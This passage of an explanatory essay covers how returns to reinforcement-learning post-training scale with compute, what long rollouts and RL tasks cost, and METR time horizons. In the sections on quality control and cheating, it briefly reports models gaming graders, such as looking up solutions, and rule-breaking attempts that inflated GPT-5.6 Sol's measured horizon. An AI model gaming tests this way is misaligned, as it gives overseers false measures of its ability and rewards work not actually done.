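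Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. They note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, also took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, on older chips, and that this was 3.75% of its pre-training compute. That share is far below the 20% that Erdil estimated for R1, and would put DeepSeek among the lower-cost rows of the cost table.

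Some choices raised the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A better loss function (the formula that turns scores into changes to the weights) and larger batches of problems also helped. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score. Using a larger model helped most. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth as much RL compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores or how to keep chips busy while rollouts finish, mainly changed the speed of learning.

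Changes that raise the ceiling are not always easy to separate from changes that speed up training. Dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling when the team tested that change alone. But when they removed one ingredient at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there.

This somewhat supports Epoch's argument, because the slope in the middle of the curve depends on both the ceiling and B, and a better recipe can improve either. It doesn't show that OpenAI's slope has improved. Putting the o3 chart into the same formula, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, gives a B of only about 0.3. OpenAI's curve climbs much more gently than ScaleRL's, but it covers a far wider range of compute, different problems and two models.

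### Larger models and agent tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, again in maths. They found that the error rate falls as a power of compute,

log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant.

Larger models have a larger k and so learn more from each FLOP, but the advantage levels off beyond 32 billion parameters. The fitted values of k stay below about 0.12, so ten times more RL compute removes at most about a quarter of the remaining errors. OpenAI's returns look rather good by this measure, since errors on its o3 chart fell from 74% to 12% over four tenfold increases in compute, each of which removed an average of 37% of the remaining errors.

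None of these fits can show how far the trend continues. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to almost twice the compute, the run trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code began to flatten. Forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

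Meta published a more recent curve than OpenAI's in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). It shows success on the training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, with smooth gains on tasks outside the training set. The chart doesn't give a return on compute, because a step uses more compute when answers get longer.

For agents, which use tools and act over many steps, the improvement from more compute depends heavily on how the developer uses it. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on work such as coding, web browsing and operating apps. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and varied the number of environments, tasks and rollouts separately. In their main maths-and-code experiment, ten times more environments removed about 61% of the loss that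 adding environments could ever remove. The corresponding figures were 45% for ten times more tasks and 22% for ten times more rollouts of the same tasks.

Only the extra rollouts took more RL compute. The researchers held the number of rollouts and training updates fixed when they added environments or tasks, so those larger gains required almost no extra GPU time, though somebody has to build the environments. In another comparison, two runs with the same compute but a different mix of data differed by 14 percentage points. These results fit Epoch's guess that better tasks and environments have raised RL's returns. He and colleagues found that new tasks helped in maths too, which is harder to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeating the same maths problems up to 25 times caused no significant loss.

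The choice of measure also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained small networks, not language models, on two video games. Average score predicted the results of larger runs poorly. The team got much better forecasts from Elo, the chess rating system, which they calculated by counting which of two agents scored higher on each level. Ten times more compute added 224 to 241 Elo points, enough on the usual scale to win about four in five comparisons against the agent with less compute. But they argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment, because in one of the games the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

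### Longer answers and short tests

In August 2025, before Ord wrote, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match one with it. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ratio was about 9x. Across three maths and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, their central estimate was around 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x.

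This is the gain from adding reasoning training at all, including the longer thinking that comes with it, so it doesn't measure the gain from the next tenfold increase in RL compute. It also applies only to suitable tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no gain, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

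Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain in Anthropic's models to training and half to longer thinking. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, attributed much less to training. On a set of hard maths problems, RL added 6 percentage points when answers stayed the same length, and answers up to 30 times longer added another 28. Ord calculated that longer answers made up 82% of the gain there, and 63% and 92% on two other benchmarks. The estimates differ partly because they classify some tokens differently. Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ho and Berg count the benefit of those tokens as training, while Ord counts it as inference.

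Longer outputs do not always mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model naturally uses more tokens on a bigger job. If its cost stays the same fraction of what a person would charge for that job, AI labour is as competitive as before.

AIME scores don't measure this kind of progress, because the problems stay the same size. The scores also can't exceed 100%. At 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, o3's 88% would reach that limit before compute had grown another tenfold, and the chart would show no gain from any further increase. On a 15-problem exam, 15 points is about two more problems solved.

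The same improvement can matter much more on a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of these jobs, while one at 98% finishes 67%, so 3 points per step become 31 points per job. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which weakens the effect. RL may also help less outside maths. Ord notes that it mostly improves skills whose results a program can check and that companies care enough about to train on, so benchmark gains may overstate progress on other skills.

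## Why does RL cost more on longer tasks, and what offsets it?

Small gains in reliability pay off most on long tasks, but long tasks are also the most expensive to practise. The model attempts each one many times, so the cost of one task in one training run is roughly

tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per task.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates the compute cost of an RL task. It prices tokens at $15 per million, xAI's price for Grok 4 output, because chips used for training could otherwise have earned that money from customers. It assumes 64 rollouts per task, as in DeepSeek's R1 run, and five uses of each task across experiments and final runs.

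| Tokens per rollout | One rollout | One run (64 rollouts) | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 1 million | $15 | $960 | $4,800 |
| 100 million | $1,500 | $96,000 | $480,000 |

In August 2025, frontier RL tasks took about 100,000 tokens on average in their experience, compared with 20,000 for a task in SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs. They expected the average to reach 500,000 within a year. The last two rows apply the same prices to the next generation of RL tasks, which Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* puts at 1 million to 100 million tokens.

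The forecast of 500,000 tokens assumes fivefold growth a year, a rate that Erdil and colleagues credit to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's finding is about the length of answers to benchmark questions, which may not grow at the same rate as the length of training rollouts. In May 2026, Cursor's rollouts were up to hundreds of thousands of tokens long, which suggests the forecast was about right for demanding coding tasks, though perhaps not for the average task.

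Erdil and his co-authors work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, and they conclude that developers should spend thousands of dollars on each task to avoid wasting compute. Lower estimates put a long rollout of software work at $0.10 to $1, rather than Mechanize's $7.50. API prices can easily be three times what the compute costs a developer, and developers also train on many smaller tasks, which lowers the average. The two estimates are closer for the hardest software tasks. Mechanize's estimate leaves out the compute for updating the weights. Tokens late in a long rollout also take more compute than early ones, since the model attends to everything already in its context.

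### One score for half a million tokens

A longer rollout doesn't necessarily teach the model more. If the grader only passes or fails the result, a rollout yields at most one bit of information, however long it is. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord puts pre-training at about 3 bits per token for most of the run, and RL with 10,000-token rollouts at less than 0.0001. He guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or two need rollouts of about a million tokens, which cuts the RL figure by another factor of 100.

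These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Knowing whether a program works may be more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that RL has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and he expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pre-training.

A low but constant amount of information per token would shift RL's curve of performance against compute to the right without changing its slope. The slope becomes shallower if rollouts lengthen during training. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total tokens grow with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.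 Assuming gains follow the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute brings half the gain it would bring at a fixed length. That would explain only part of the gap Ord sees between RL and pre-training.

The one-bit maximum also requires a task that the model passes half the time. At a pass rate p, the average information per rollout is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to about 0.14 bits when p is 2%. A group of 64 rollouts at that rate has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. The rest of the time all 64 rollouts fail, and GRPO learns nothing from compute that cost $480 at Mechanize's prices.

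Task length poorly predicts which tasks a model can learn from. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. Only the remaining third gave the mixed results that GRPO needs. METR makes six attempts per task, so a GRPO group of 64 attempts would include a success on some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

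Even a group with mixed results gives a noisy signal. GRPO applies one score to every token in a rollout, so if an agent makes a fatal mistake early and then does hours of good work, the update discourages the good work too. Such errors average out over many rollouts, but longer rollouts require more of them. In the conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), who head the RL company General Reasoning, use the term "curse of the horizon" for this problem, in which the variance of the update grows with rollout length and rare rewards amplify it.

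Long rollouts also slow training. At 50 tokens a second, writing 500,000 tokens takes nearly three hours, not counting the time tools take to run. If every training step waited for rollouts of that length, a three-month run could complete fewer than 800 steps.

### Buying the tasks

Developers also have to build or buy the tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs about this market for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Environments can cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

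Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never passes, the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it independently. One interviewee suggested including some tasks the model can't yet do, since they may become learnable later in the run, and dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A better model therefore needs new, harder tasks, even if the old ones still work.

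The interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. They said experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. Graders need many rounds of testing, because models find ways to score well without doing the work, such as looking up the solution. Checking tasks gets harder as they get longer, because someone may have to spend days on a task to confirm that it is possible. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

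Labs still spend much less on environments than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Mechanize argues that labs should spend about as much on a task as on the compute used to train on it. That could still be right, because most research compute goes to other things. $1 billion would pay for a million tasks at $1,000 each, and training on them at $2,400 of compute per task would cost $2.4 billion.

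### Getting more from each rollout

Partial credit, such as points for each test a program passes, can provide more than one bit of information per rollout. Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, and the approach only works where the value of half-finished work can be measured.

Developers can also train on parts of a job. Ten pieces of 50,000 tokens take about as many tokens as one rollout of 500,000, but they yield ten scores and can run at the same time. Interconnects suspects that OpenAI did something like this for Deep Research, which can generate millions of tokens for one query. OpenAI wrote that it had used the same RL methods as for o1 on tasks that required a browser and programming tools. Interconnects takes this to mean that the model learnt the individual skills, and that prompting and longer running times accounted for the rest of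 the product's ability. This is a plausible reading of a brief launch post. If other developers work the same way, their average rollout may be much shorter than the jobs their agents do. However, a model trained only on pieces gets little practice at planning the whole job or recovering from an early mistake.

Taylor and Taylor favour adding a critic, a second model that estimates partway through a rollout how likely the rollout is to succeed. The training program can then reward a good move before the task ends. But the developer has to train the critic too, and if its estimates are wrong, the program rewards the wrong moves.

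Fine-tuning on successful attempts avoids some of the compute RL requires, because one good rollout is enough to imitate, whereas GRPO needs several with different results. Barber and Denain report that fine-tuning is more practical where good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not, and that one start-up founder saw more interest in it from labs behind the frontier. The method still needs a first success, which for the hardest tasks may require RL, a stronger model or an expensive human demonstration.

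Asynchronous RL avoids waiting for slow rollouts by updating the model on finished ones while other chips continue with the rest. Some rollouts then come from an older version of the model, and learning can become unstable if that version is too old. Taylor and Taylor found that a lag of up to eight steps is normally acceptable. Asynchronous RL doesn't reduce the number of tokens, though, and a rollout that took weeks would still fall too far behind the current model.

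### Cheaper tokens, harder tasks

Running a model also gets cheaper every year as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, chips improve, and software generates tokens more efficiently. Models can also learn to reason in fewer words, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

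The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only threefold, so the newer model's tokens were about three times as expensive, and the saving came entirely from using fewer of them. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch's rough estimate of 5x to 10x for the cost of a given capability. Estimates vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 maths problems but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. Epoch also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

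Even if a fixed capability gets 5x to 10x cheaper each year, that doesn't cancel out fivefold annual growth in rollouts, because the price falls on tasks that models can already do, and RL needs tasks that they still often fail. Epoch imagines a job that costs $50,000 with the first capable model, $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At those prices, 64 attempts would cost $3.2 million at the start and $32,000 two years later. By then the leading models might pass the task nearly every time and have little left to learn from it. A developer that wants to be first therefore has to train at the early price instead of waiting for it to fall.

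### Task length and the cost of an attempt

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can manage. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different lengths, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes difficulty in human time, and the agent is usually several times faster.

Time horizons have recently doubled about every three and a half to four months, a roughly 8- to 11-fold increase per year. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. Part of this acceleration may come from the time scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes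 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In May 2026, METR also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

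Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how attempts that broke the rules were scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Developers face the same problem in training, where a grader rewards cheating that it fails to detect.

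In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This doesn't rule out the slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* for 2026 or 2027, since exponential growth can continue with a longer doubling time. Models did worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Taylor and Taylor report a similar weakness on KellyBench, which simulates a year of betting on Premier League football. Every frontier model they tested lost money on average.

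Longer horizons would be less impressive if agents reached them only by spending much more. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to estimate agents' cost per hour of human work from a METR chart. At their cheapest, models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3). Near their maximum horizons, costs rose to $13 an hour for Grok 4, about $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but noted that METR had based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on o1, which was unusually expensive.

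METR's data on individual attempts point to much lower costs. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Ord's method gives a higher figure because it takes the budget an agent needs for the longest tasks it solves and divides it by the shorter 50% horizon. Across models, successful attempts near the horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and this share shows no upward trend. Counting only successes favours cheap tasks, and including failures raises the cost considerably for o1 and o3, though not for most other models. Still, the horizon doubles about every three months even when agents' spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost, so high spending doesn't seem to have driven the trend.

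These figures also give a rough estimate of the cost of RL, because a training rollout is the same kind of attempt. If one attempt costs 3% of a person's pay for the task, 64 attempts cost about twice that pay. At $120 an hour, that is about $1,800 per training run for an eight-hour task and $9,200 for a 40-hour task. As long as the 3% holds, the cost of training on a task rises in proportion to the time a person would take to do it.

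It is harder to estimate how much the extra training compute lengthens the time horizon. In a fit of METR's horizons to Epoch AI's compute estimates, the horizon grows about fivefold for every tenfold increase in training compute, or about threefold among GPT models alone. But the GPT fit uses only four models, all from before reasoning training, and both fits attribute gains from better algorithms to compute. Khatri and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, using the same training method at two answer lengths, and found that longer answers led to a higher final score. However, their maths answers involved none of the tools or delays that make agent rollouts expensive.
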